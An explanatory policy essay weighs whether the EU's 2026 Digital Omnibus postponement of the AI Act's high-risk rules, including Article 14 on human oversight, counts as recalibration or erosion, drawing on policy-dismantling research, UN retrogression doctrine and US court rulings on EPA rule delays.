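# Does postponing binding AI rules erode human oversight of AI? Criteria for judging the EU AI Act delay

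## What did the EU postpone, and what stayed on schedule?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. In July 2026, six days before most of the Act was to start applying, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems by 12 to 16 months. The postponed rules include Article 14, which requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee, overrule and stop them.

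Defenders of the postponement say it adjusts the schedule because technical standards are late, while critics say it weakens the law. Judging between them requires knowing how the Act works and which of its dates moved.

### How the Act sorts AI by risk

Most of the Act's duties depend on what an AI system is for, and fewer depend on the technology inside it. *AI Act*, an overview of the law by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act now bans nine practices outright, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. At the next level, companies may sell and use high-risk systems, but only under strict duties. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is transparency, such as making sure people know when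 they are dealing with a machine. Most AI poses little or no risk, and the Act imposes almost no duties on it.

An AI system can count as high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a commentary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating people's credit. A provider may treat a system in one of these fields as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but must document that assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database.

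A system can also count as high-risk because of the product it is part of. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices. If a product covered by these laws needs a third-party conformity assessment (an independent check of whether it meets the legal requirements), the high-risk rules cover AI that is the product itself or a safety component of it. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. For some Annex I laws, including civil aviation law, the high-risk requirements apply to companies only through later rules made under those laws.

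Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose AI models. These can be used for many tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots. If a company builds a CV-sorting tool on a large language model, the model's developer has duties under Chapter V and the company has duties under the high-risk rules. The Omnibus postponed the company's duties but did not change the dates of the developer's duties.

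### Entry into force and application

An EU regulation becomes law on the day it enters into force, and from then on only another law can change or repeal it. But nobody has to comply with a duty in it until that duty's application date. Lawmakers leave a gap between the two dates so that companies can redesign their products and governments can set up supervisory authorities.

Article 113 of the AI Act sets the dates from which its rules apply. In the original text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Article 113*, the general date was 2 August 2026. The date was 2 February 2025 for the definitions and bans, and 2 August 2025 for the rules on general-purpose models, supervisory bodies and most of the rules on penalties. For high-risk AI in regulated products, it was 2 August 2027.

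Article 14, on human oversight, has been in force since August 2024, but providers will not have to comply with it until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What the high-risk rules require

The EU postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, except Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to write guidelines. The postponed rules mainly bind providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use those systems at work. A deployer may be an employer, a bank, a hospital or a public office.

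Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. The provider must run a risk management process (Article 9), train and test the system on data that meet quality criteria (Article 10), and write technical documentation that lets authorities judge compliance (Article 11). The system must record its operation in logs (Article 12) and come with the information the deployer needs to use it properly (Article 13). Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Parliament and Council say these requirements address risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency.

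Other articles require the provider to have a quality management system (Article 17) and to take each system through a conformity assessment before sale. An independent "notified body" carries out the assessment for some systems, and the provider does it for others.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer's duties in full. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the supervising authority. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Anyone who uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. Police need authorisation from a court or a comparable authority to search for a particular suspect using biometric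 identification after the fact, for instance face recognition on recorded footage. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

Much of this is in broad language, and the Act sets no figure for how much testing is enough. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. These are technical standards that the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a provider who follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider who does not use one has to demonstrate compliance in another way, usually with more work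 and less certainty about the result. The lawmakers justified the postponement by the late arrival of these standards and other guidance, and by delays in setting up national authorities.

### Article 14: understanding, overriding and stopping a system

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their user interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. The Omnibus did not alter the wording, which is available in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether from the intended use or from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It matters particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data and testing.

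The right amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In a hiring tool, for example, the provider might include a screen that shows the recruiter which parts of a CV lowered its score, and might specify that a second recruiter must read a sample of the rejected applications.

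Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseer to do. The list includes understanding the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance, and interpreting its output correctly using the available interpretation tools. The provider must also supply the system in a way that helps the overseer stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. This applies above all to systems that give recommendations, where a person formally decides every case but may in practice only confirm what the system proposed.

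The overseer must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter, for example, must be able to invite the candidate the tool ranked last.

Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters most for AI in physical products. For example, cutting the power to a surgical robot during an operation would be an unsafe way to stop it.

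Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a system need not provide all of them in full. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by their faces, it adds a stricter rule. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

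Article 14 requires providers to build systems that people can oversee, but it doesn't require deployers to assign anyone to oversee them. Article 26(2) requires deployers to give that task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it. Both duties start on the same day, and the Omnibus postponed both.

### How the dates moved

The European Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Commission had first held a public consultation, a call for evidence, a panel of small and medium-sized enterprises, and a "reality check" in which stakeholders described their experience with the Act. The Omnibus needed approval from both the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments.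 Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and negotiators for the two institutions reached a political agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the act on 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

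The table sets the old dates beside the new ones.

| Duty | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems by use (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| At least one AI regulatory sandbox at national level | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content (Article 50(2)), for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

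The dates for high-risk systems matter mostly for new systems, since Article 111(2) exempts most of those already on the market until their design changes significantly. A regulatory sandbox is a controlled environment in which companies can develop and test AI for a limited time, under an authority's supervision, before they put it on the market. Governments must set one up, either alone or jointly with other member states. The marking duty applies to providers whose systems generate synthetic audio, images, video or text. They get the extra four months only for systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, and had to comply at once for any system they released after that.

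### What was not postponed

The eight original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Omnibus did not change that date. It added a ninth, which applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate imagery of people without their consent. The duty of providers and deployers to promote AI literacy among their staff also dates from February 2025 and continues in amended form.

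The duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, as planned. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2027 to adapt, according to Stieffatre's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*, a report for the news service Agence Europe. That deadline predates the Omnibus. The Commission gained the power to penalise providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, also on schedule.

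Article 50, on transparency, also kept its date of 2 August 2026, though existing systems got four more months. *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules*, a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, says the article applies when AI interacts directly with people, generates synthetic content, is used for emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, or creates deepfakes or text on matters of public interest. Article 50 covers every AI system in those situations, whether or not it is high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement of the rules on prohibitions, transparency, AI literacy and general-purpose models also began on 2 August 2026, at both national and EU level.

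## What would it mean for human oversight of AI to erode?

Human oversight of AI erodes when people suffer a lasting loss of their ability to check, correct or stop AI systems and those who run them. Lawful steps can cause this loss. A recalibration, by contrast, changes a rule's timing or details but keeps the intended protection or secures it better.

A postponement can turn out to be either recalibration or erosion. Suppose a city orders landlords to fit smoke alarms by January, then gives them another year because the shops have no alarms to sell. If every flat has an alarm a year later, the city has recalibrated its rule. If the landlords spend the year lobbying for a second extension, or if flats rented out before the new date are permanently exempt, tenants have lost protection they may not get back.

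### Three levels of oversight

People oversee AI at three levels. A person supervises a particular system in use, as a recruiter does with a CV-sorting tool. A public authority inspects the companies that build and use such systems, and can fine them. A legislature makes rules that bind developers, and corrects them when they turn out badly. The same delay can affect each level differently.

Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to give the recruiter real control, which takes more than putting a person in front of a screen. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on legal penalties and human oversight, cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems address the same concern by keeping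 a system in the high-risk class if the person who reviews its output before a decision cannot in fact overturn it. Until December 2027, the Act does not oblige the provider of a new hiring tool to give the recruiter that power, though some providers may do so anyway because their customers want it.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a test from political theory to the authority. Accountability exists if the authority can observe what a company does, make the company justify it, and impose consequences. Rost also asks whether anyone outside the company can correct, constrain or halt an AI system. He rates the AI Act "strained" on accountability and "adequate" on correction, on a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. He acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings, and his reasons are more useful than the ratings themselves. The Act relies heavily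 on providers to assess themselves, and governments were slow to set up supervision. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had designated both of the national authorities the Act requires.

During the delay, these authorities cannot enforce Article 14, but they have longer to hire and train staff. The European Parliament and Council also used the Omnibus to give the Commission's AI Office the full powers of a market surveillance authority, including to investigate and fine, over the AI systems in its remit. Inspection could therefore be stronger after the delay, even though the recruiter has no guaranteed override for 16 months.

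The legislature has to be able to bind developers and to correct its own rules, and a postponement is evidence about both abilities. A parliament would be worse at oversight if it could not delay an unworkable duty, but if it delays whenever companies are unready, it cannot bind them, because they learn that they can put off a duty by not preparing for it. Rost writes that the deferral raises the question of whether the regime can correct itself. The answer depends on whether Parliament and the Council were responding to a fault in the rules or to discomfort with them.

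### The argument that postponement is erosion

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* introduces a joint analysis by nine civil society organisations, which call the Omnibus a rollback of safeguards that had not yet started to apply. They write that "Delaying safeguards is not a neutral administrative step." The organisations do not set out their case as a formal argument, but it needs roughly these premises:

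1. A duty that a legislature has enacted, with an application date, is already part of human oversight.
2. Postponing the date removes the duty for a time.
3. Removing part of oversight without compensation is a loss.
4. A loss that lasts, or that leads to further losses, is erosion.

Together they imply that an uncompensated postponement is erosion if its effects last or compound.

#### Is a duty part of oversight before it applies?

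The obvious objection to calling the delay an erosion is that no provider has yet had to comply with Article 14, so no recruiter has lost an override that the law guaranteed. As the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), the Omnibus does not suspend or defer obligations that already apply.

Taken strictly, the objection implies, implausibly, that Parliament and the Council could have repealed Article 14 on 1 August 2026, the day before it was due to apply to hiring tools, without taking anything from anyone. It also leaves out the effects an application date can have before it arrives. A provider may have assigned engineers to an override function in 2025 because of the date, and a government may have set up an inspectorate for the same reason.

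The delay is comparable to a postponed pay rise. If a contract promises a worker higher pay from January and the employer postpones it by 16 months, the worker has lost something even though she never received the higher wage. A defender of the delay can answer that she has lost a claim to money, not money she already had. By the same reasoning, job applicants have lost a promise of oversight but no oversight they already had.

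That answer works for the recruiter and the authority, whose new abilities would have begun only on the application date. It fails for the legislature because Parliament and the Council had already used their ability to bind developers when they adopted the Act in 2024, and developers had begun to plan around it. The premise therefore holds fully for the legislature and in a weaker form for the other two.

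#### Does postponement remove the duty only for a time?

For most systems, the human oversight duty starts on the new date, but for some it may never arrive. Parliament and the Council confirm in the Omnibus that the exemption for systems already on the market covers a whole type and model. A provider that lawfully sells one unit before the date can keep selling identical units afterward without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Under the old timetable, the same tool would have had to comply from its first sale.

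The delay may also take away less than the premise implies. If providers did not know how to comply in August 2026 and no authority was ready to check, applying the duty on time would have protected job applicants less than its wording suggests.

#### What would compensate for the delay?

Another protection could make up for the delay by covering the same people in the meantime, or the postponed duty could do so by working better when it takes effect. The new ban on AI systems that generate intimate imagery without consent may be a good rule, but it neither covers job applicants in the meantime nor improves the duty they are waiting for, because it protects different people from a different harm.

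Other laws fill part of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, still applies, although AlgorithmWatch argues that it urgently needs stronger enforcement. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have adapted civil procedure to the difficulty of proving harm by AI, but the Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* finds no successor in preparation.

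Defenders of the delay argue mainly that it will allow better protection later. Parliament and the Council say that starting without standards and guidance would have raised costs and risked uneven application across member states. If they are right, an applicant in 2028 may be better off than under the original timetable, but someone who applies in 2026 will not benefit. When the Commission proposed its wider digital package, Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) quoted Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch, who warned that a person could lose out on a loan because of a biased model without knowing it. A duty that starts in December 2027 will not reopen a loan refusal from October 2026. Later improvements can make up for the delay for the public as a whole, but not for the people whom the duty would have helped had it started on time.

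#### When does a loss become erosion?

The last premise is close to a definition, so the disagreement is about whether the loss of oversight lasts. A refused loan can harm someone for decades, but that loss is temporary if the EU has working oversight of lending systems from December 2027.

The loss of oversight could last beyond the new date if some systems remain exempt or if the rules are postponed again. Critics also expect the delay to affect how companies behave. AlgorithmWatch warns that powerful companies will treat implementation as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike", and EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, warns in *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) of a rulebook "permanently open to pressure". Such an effect is plausible, because a company that expects the date to move again puts off its preparations, and if enough companies do so, their unreadiness becomes the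 reason for another postponement. But one postponement cannot confirm this prediction.

The argument is valid, but accepting all four premises doesn't settle whether the delay is recalibration or erosion. That also depends on whether the delay leads to better protection and whether it ends, neither of which anyone could know on the day Parliament voted. Much depends on what companies, authorities and lawmakers do with the extra time.

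### Four baselines

Whether the delay counts as a loss, and how large a loss, also depends on which of four plausible baselines it is compared with.

| Baseline | What the delay is compared with | Result for the high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Practice today | What companies had to do just before the Omnibus | No loss |
| Enacted timetable | What the 2024 Act required from August 2026 and August 2027 | A loss of 16 or 12 months, and longer for exempt systems |
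| Likely events without a delay | What companies and authorities would really have done in August 2026 | Probably a smaller loss, of unknown size |
| The law's stated purpose | The protection the Act is supposed to achieve | Depends on whether the later duties work better |

The delay looks best when compared with today's practice, but this baseline ranks two changes in a way that few people on either side would. The duty on AI literacy already applied before the Omnibus (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026). Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now they only have to take measures that support such understanding. Under this baseline, that change counts as a loss, while 16 months without binding rules on human oversight count as no loss at all.

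Critics of the Omnibus compare it with the enacted timetable. This baseline is public and precise and requires no forecast, but using it means assuming that the law would have worked fully from the first day.

The third baseline corrects for that. According to Euronews, the Commission attributed the delay to poor implementation by member states and to companies' need for more time. Rost reports that 14 member states had designated no authority by the August 2025 deadline, which supports the first reason but is less informative about August 2026. A duty binds companies even where no inspector is ready, and some would have complied out of caution or because a customer's contract required it.

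Another problem with this baseline is that the governments that failed to appoint authorities also sit in the Council, which approved the delay. If their lateness lowers the baseline, a postponement looks less harmful the less they prepare, and a government that prepared nothing could call any delay harmless. Comparing the delay with what would really have happened without it is the right way to estimate how much people lost, but a poor way to decide who is responsible.

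Parliament and the Council appeal to the law's purpose when they write that the Omnibus makes the Act easier to implement without reducing the level of protection that its provisions seek to achieve. On this view, human oversight that works in December 2027 could be worth more than oversight that existed only on paper in August 2026. But the Act also aims to promote the uptake of AI and support innovation, so almost any compromise serves one of its purposes. The purpose of protection also has no deadline, so even a ten-year delay would be consistent with it if the protection eventually arrived.

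The enacted timetable is the best baseline for measuring erosion because it records what the legislature promised, and missed deadlines don't lower it. Evidence about likely conditions in August 2026 can then justify a lower estimate of the loss. The law's purpose is useful later, for judging whether the extra time improved oversight.

### Policy dismantling and drift

Political scientists have faced the same problem in studying cuts to welfare and environmental policy. *Dismantling Public Policy* (edited by Bauer, Jordan, Green-Pedersen and Héritier, 2012) sets out a framework for measuring and explaining "policy dismantling", the reduction or removal of existing policy. Its dimensions include density, intensity and "formal intensity". Density is the number of laws and of separate instruments within them. Intensity is how strict the instruments are and how much they cover. Formal intensity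 is the capacity to implement the rules, meaning the administrative resources and enforcement procedures behind them.

In *Dismantling the Acquis?*, a study of EU environmental law, Gravey and Jordan (2015) give the examples of replacing six directives with one, which reduces density, and raising the permitted level of a pollutant, which lowers intensity.

The delay is hard to score on these measures. The new dates remove no instrument and leave the wording of Article 14 as strict as before. None of the six dimensions that Gravey and Jordan coded covers application dates, so one coder might record the delay as a more lenient setting and another as no change. Gravey and Jordan did not code the capacity to implement, because changes in it are hard to interpret without detailed knowledge of each case and country. That dimension may matter most for the AI Act. Member states can use the extra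 months to build up their authorities, or they can treat the later date as a reason to put off that work.

The same literature distinguishes four strategies, according to whether politicians actively decide to dismantle a policy and whether they want the public to notice. Gravey and Jordan, in *Policy dismantling at EU level*, a later article, set them out as follows:

- **Default:** politicians take no decision and attract little attention. They leave a policy as it is while conditions change, and protection falls as a result.
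- **Arena-shifting:** politicians decide to move a policy somewhere else, such as to another level of government, with little publicity.
- **Symbolic action:** politicians announce cuts loudly but do not carry them out.
- **Active dismantling:** politicians cut a policy openly and may want the credit for it.

The AI Act delay was an open decision, which points towards active dismantling. But Parliament and the Council claim no credit for cutting protection, and deny that they have cut it. Their denial doesn't settle much, because politicians may say they are simplifying rules whether or not they are also weakening them. Gravey and Jordan found that politicians who openly tried to weaken environmental rules often insisted that they were not deregulating. In 2004, a group of governments due to hold the Council presidency agreed on a joint list of laws to cut back, and calling the exercise "simplification"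 helped to win over more states.

One other change in the Omnibus looks more like arena-shifting. It moves AI in machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to machinery law, where the Commission must add requirements that give a consistent level of protection.

Dismantling by default is close to what the American political scientist Jacob Hacker calls policy drift. A policy drifts when its text stays the same but circumstances change, so that it no longer does what it used to do. The US federal minimum wage is a common example. Congress sets it in dollars, so inflation lowers its value every year that Congress doesn't raise it. Hacker argues that inaction can be deliberate. Opponents who lack the votes to repeal a policy may only need to block updates to it.

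Postponing a duty gives drift more time to occur, though the postponement itself is not drift because it takes a vote. Parliament and the Council wrote Article 14 for the systems they could foresee in 2024. If hiring tools change so much by December 2027 that a recruiter can no longer follow their output, the same wording will secure less oversight than its drafters intended. Parliament and the Council can choose to counter drift, as they did with the ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, which they justified by the spread of systems that produce it since they adopted the Act.

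EU environmental law offers some evidence of how often attempts to dismantle laws succeed. In a 2015 study, Gravey and Jordan compared 68 texts, the successive versions of 18 families of laws that governments or the Commission had publicly targeted. Fourteen families had something cut. For example, the Drinking Water Directive relaxed its limits on chloride, nitrites and sodium. But the most common result was no change, and cuts made up only 21 per cent of the coded changes in the number of instruments, 8 per cent of those in strictness and 6 per cent of those in scope.

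In their later article, they used documents and 17 interviews to explain why large-scale dismantling did not happen between 1992 and 2016. Many early attempts were symbolic, and although later ones were more serious, their backers could not build a large enough coalition of governments and EU institutions. In one case, over 500,000 people backed environmental groups in a consultation on the EU's two main nature protection laws, and in December 2016 the Commission declared the laws fit for purpose.

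Other research is less reassuring. Lenschow, Burns and Zito (2020), in *Dismantling, disintegration or continuing stealthy integration in European Union environmental policy?*, cite a study that found the density and intensity of environmental policy fell between 2004 and 2014. They also report that Knill, Steinebach and Fernández-i-Marín found the Commission took much less enforcement action after 2010, while its public statements on the environment stayed ambitious. Counting changes in legal texts would not reveal this drop in enforcement.

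This record is some reason not to assume that one reopening of the AI Act will start a general retreat, but the environmental laws had defenders that the high-risk rules lack. Lenschow and colleagues cite research on welfare states which found that people who have benefited from a policy mobilise to protect it. Nobody has yet used Article 14 to overturn a machine's decision, so few people outside specialist groups will notice its absence. The institutions have also changed. Gravey and Jordan attributed the survival of environmental law partly to resistance from the Commission and Parliament, but they already saw the Commission moving towards active support for cuts. The Commission proposed the AI Act delay, and Parliament approved it.

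### Why lawful procedure does not settle the question

Parliament and the Council adopted the delay through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). Its resolution records that the European Central Bank and two advisory committees had given their opinions beforehand. AlgorithmWatch criticises the process for weak evidence, a rushed timetable and the lack of a proper impact assessment. These complaints concern the quality of the process more than its legality.

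A lawful vote establishes that Parliament and the Council had the authority to decide, but the effect of their decision is a separate question. For example, if a parliament lawfully abolishes a food inspectorate, the country will still have less food inspection.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a more general reason for not relying on legality. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any coordinated attempt to seize power. In one mechanism it describes, companies that profit from replacing people with AI use their wealth to influence regulation, and the new rules make them richer and more influential. Each step could be legal. If such a process is possible, the legality of a step is no evidence that it is harmless.

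*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), among others, criticizes the hypothesis, which concerns changes far larger than a 16-month delay. The hypothesis does not show that the Omnibus is part of such a process. Most lawful concessions to industry have nothing to do with disempowerment, and some fix mistakes.

Because the delay was enacted lawfully, the institutions that enacted it can reverse it. Parliament and the Council can restore a duty or refuse to postpone it again, and voters can replace the members who supported the delay. But Kulveit and colleagues list voting among the controls that AI may weaken. The delay is easiest to reverse while voting still works as a control, and harder if the companies that benefit from the delay also gain more influence over the next deadline.

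## How do courts and human rights bodies judge a step backwards?

When governments cut social spending after the 2008 financial crisis, a United Nations committee had to decide which lawful cuts to protection were acceptable. American courts faced a similar task when an environmental agency postponed its own safety rules, and those cases are the closest to the AI Act delay. Neither the committee nor the courts have authority over the EU's timetable, but each has worked out what a government should have to show before it takes a step backwards.

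### The United Nations test

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is a 1966 treaty that covers rights such as work, health care, education and social security. It requires governments to make steady progress towards these rights with the resources they have, rather than secure them all at once, and a committee of experts monitors them. Human rights lawyers use the term "retrogressive measure" for a step that lowers the level of protection already reached, and a state that takes such a step has to justify it.

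The legal scholar Ben Warwick (2019), in *Unwinding retrogression*, traces this doctrine to a single sentence that the Committee wrote in 1990. He counts nine versions of it since. The fullest is in General Comment 19, the Committee's 2007 guidance on social security. A government that wants to cut unemployment benefit, for example, must show that it is already using all the resources available to it and that the Covenant rights, taken together, justify the cut. Under paragraph 42, which the Committee restated in *Public debt, austerity measures and the International Covenant* (2016), the Committee also examines whether:

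- the government had a reasonable justification;
- it examined the alternatives comprehensively;
- the affected groups genuinely took part in examining the measure and the alternatives;
- the measure discriminates, directly or indirectly;
- it will have a sustained impact on the right, affect acquired rights unreasonably, or leave anyone without the essential minimum;
- there was an independent review at national level.

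In 2012, when many governments were cutting budgets, the chairperson of the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wrote to every state in the Covenant. The *Letter dated 16 May 2012 addressed by the Chairperson of the Committee* sets four conditions for a policy that takes a step backwards on Covenant rights. The policy must be temporary and cover only the period of crisis. It must be necessary and proportionate, meaning that any other policy, or doing nothing, would harm Covenant rights more. It must not discriminate, and the government must take all possible steps to keep disadvantaged people from bearing a disproportionate share of the harm. The government must also identify a minimum core of rights and protect it at all times.

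Warwick (2016), in *Socio-economic rights during economic crises*, objects that the chairperson's letter made backward steps easier to justify. He argues that two of its four conditions add nothing, because states already had to avoid discrimination and protect the minimum core. The other two require a measure to be temporary, and to be necessary and proportionate. The chairperson left out the earlier requirements that states examine alternatives, involve the people affected and submit to independent review.

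According to Warwick, the two remaining conditions resemble clauses in other treaties that let governments suspend some rights in an emergency. The Covenant has no such clause, and the Committee used to remind states that social rights matter more in a crisis. Warwick finds "necessary and proportionate" ambiguous. On a strict reading, a government must choose whichever policy harms Covenant rights least. He thinks the Committee meant something closer to a looser reading, under which a government may weigh those rights against economic needs and a pressing enough need could outweigh them.

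On the strict reading, Parliament and the Council would have to show that starting the AI Act's high-risk duties on time would have protected people less well than starting them late, whereas on the loose reading it might be enough that complying without standards would have been expensive. The strict reading better fits the distinction between recalibration and erosion, because a change that only saves companies money does not maintain or improve protection.

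The letter's legal weight is uncertain. Warwick reports a suggestion that it may not even count as soft law (guidance that influences states without binding them). Even so, of the next 54 states it examined, the Committee reminded ten of the letter or repeated its wording to them. The Committee's 2016 statement set out the letter's conditions alongside the six older questions, which answers part of Warwick's objection. It also replaced the letter's reference to a period of crisis with a requirement that measures stay in place only as far as necessary.

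Anyone applying these tests to the AI Act must first decide whether anything has gone backwards. In his 2019 article, Warwick builds on work by Nolan, Lusiani and Courtis to distinguish backward measures from backward effects. Repealing a law that guarantees social housing is a backward measure, which a lawyer can identify by comparing the texts, even while the repeal is still a draft. If the law stays the same but the need for housing outgrows the supply, the effect is backward. Proving a backward effect takes evidence of how people live and what caused the shortage.

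On this distinction, the new dates look like a backward measure, but their effect depends on what would have happened without the delay. Even calling them a backward measure is open to doubt, because the doctrine holds states to what they have already achieved, and Article 14 did not yet apply to anyone.

The Committee's practice does not help much with such borderline cases. Warwick found that it mentioned the doctrine only nine times in its conclusions on individual countries in the five years after the financial crisis. There were many cuts to examine, so he blames confusion in the doctrine.

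### Three American delays

American courts have heard challenges to the delay of rules that nobody yet had to obey. Federal agencies write detailed rules under statutes passed by Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposal and take public comments before it makes, amends or repeals a rule, a process known as notice and comment. In three cases, opponents challenged the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in a federal appeals court for postponing or suspending a finished rule.

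#### Toxic waste, 1981

The first case concerned industrial waste that factories discharge into public sewage treatment works. In January 1981, EPA published final amendments to its rules on how industry must treat this waste before discharging it. On 27 March, three days before the amendments were due to take effect, EPA postponed them indefinitely without taking comments. According to its *Reinstatement of 1981 Amendments* (1982), it did so to allow time for an impact analysis under a new presidential order. The postponement also removed the deadline for some electroplating factories to meet a separate set of standards, which was three years after one of the amendments took effect.

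In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1982), the Third Circuit held that EPA's postponement of regulatory amendments was itself a rule, so EPA could not make it without notice and comment. The court reasoned that an effective date is an essential part of any rule, because a rule without one "would never require adherence". If an agency could drop the date at will, it could repeal a rule without following the procedure for repeal. The approaching deadline did not excuse EPA from taking comments. The court ordered EPA to reinstate all the amendments, effective from the original date.

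Ford Motor Company, which supported EPA, argued that the amendments were not yet final because they had not taken effect. The court held that a rule is final once the agency publishes it in final form. The ruling supports the view that a duty counts before anyone has to obey it. EPA later conceded that the amendments improved on the old rules and that companies and the public had gone without those improvements during the delay.

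The AI Act delay has fixed dates, so it is harder to see as a repeal than an indefinite postponement would be. But the Third Circuit relied on an earlier decision about a fixed delay, in which the government had put off for six months a requirement that coal operators supply underground miners with emergency breathing devices. The court in that case counted the delay as a substantive rule because it had real effects on the industry and the public.

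#### Methane leaks, 2017

The D.C. Circuit's *Clean Air Council v. E. Scott Pruitt* (2017) concerned a delay of only 90 days. A 2016 rule had given oil and gas companies until 3 June 2017 to check for methane leaks, and 30 days to repair any they found. Two days after that deadline, EPA suspended these duties, backdating the suspension to 2 June, while it reconsidered the rule at the industry's request. It soon proposed to extend the suspension by two years.

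The majority held that such an order amounts to amending or revoking a rule, because it frees companies from penalties they would otherwise face. One judge dissented, arguing that only forcing companies to comply has obvious consequences for them. The majority compared this to claiming that taking on a debt has legal consequences but forgiving one does not.

EPA also claimed an inherent power to suspend a rule briefly, but the court found none, because an agency can do only what Congress has authorised. Congress had allowed suspensions of up to three months where someone raised a central objection that had been impracticable to raise during the comment period. The companies had been able to raise their objections then. According to Jenner & Block's *U.S. EPA's Stay of Methane Rule May Have Hit a "Speed Bump"* (2017), a law firm's commentary, the court observed that EPA had even written some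 of the industry's comments into the final rule. The judges left EPA free to reconsider the rule, as long as it followed the proper procedure.

#### Chemical accidents, 2017 to 2019

The closest review of the reasons for a delay came in the D.C. Circuit's *Air Alliance Houston v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2018). In January 2017, EPA had published a rule on preventing and responding to accidents at chemical plants. The rule followed a series of disasters, including a 2013 explosion in West, Texas, that killed twelve first responders. After a change of president, EPA delayed the rule three times, the last time by 20 months. EPA took public comments before the last delay but still lost, because the Clean Air Act capped delays for reconsideration at three months and because the court found EPA's reasons inadequate.

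EPA's main reason for the delay was that it needed time to reconsider the rule. The judges pointed out that agencies regularly reconsider rules already in effect. They said EPA had not explained why this one had to wait, why it needed 20 months, why it delayed the entire rule when different provisions had different dates, or why it had abandoned its earlier reasons for choosing those dates. EPA made no finding that the plants needed longer to comply, and the court called the delay "calculated to enable non-compliance". EPA also cited the industry's worry that the rule would create security risks, but admitted it had not concluded that the worry was justified.

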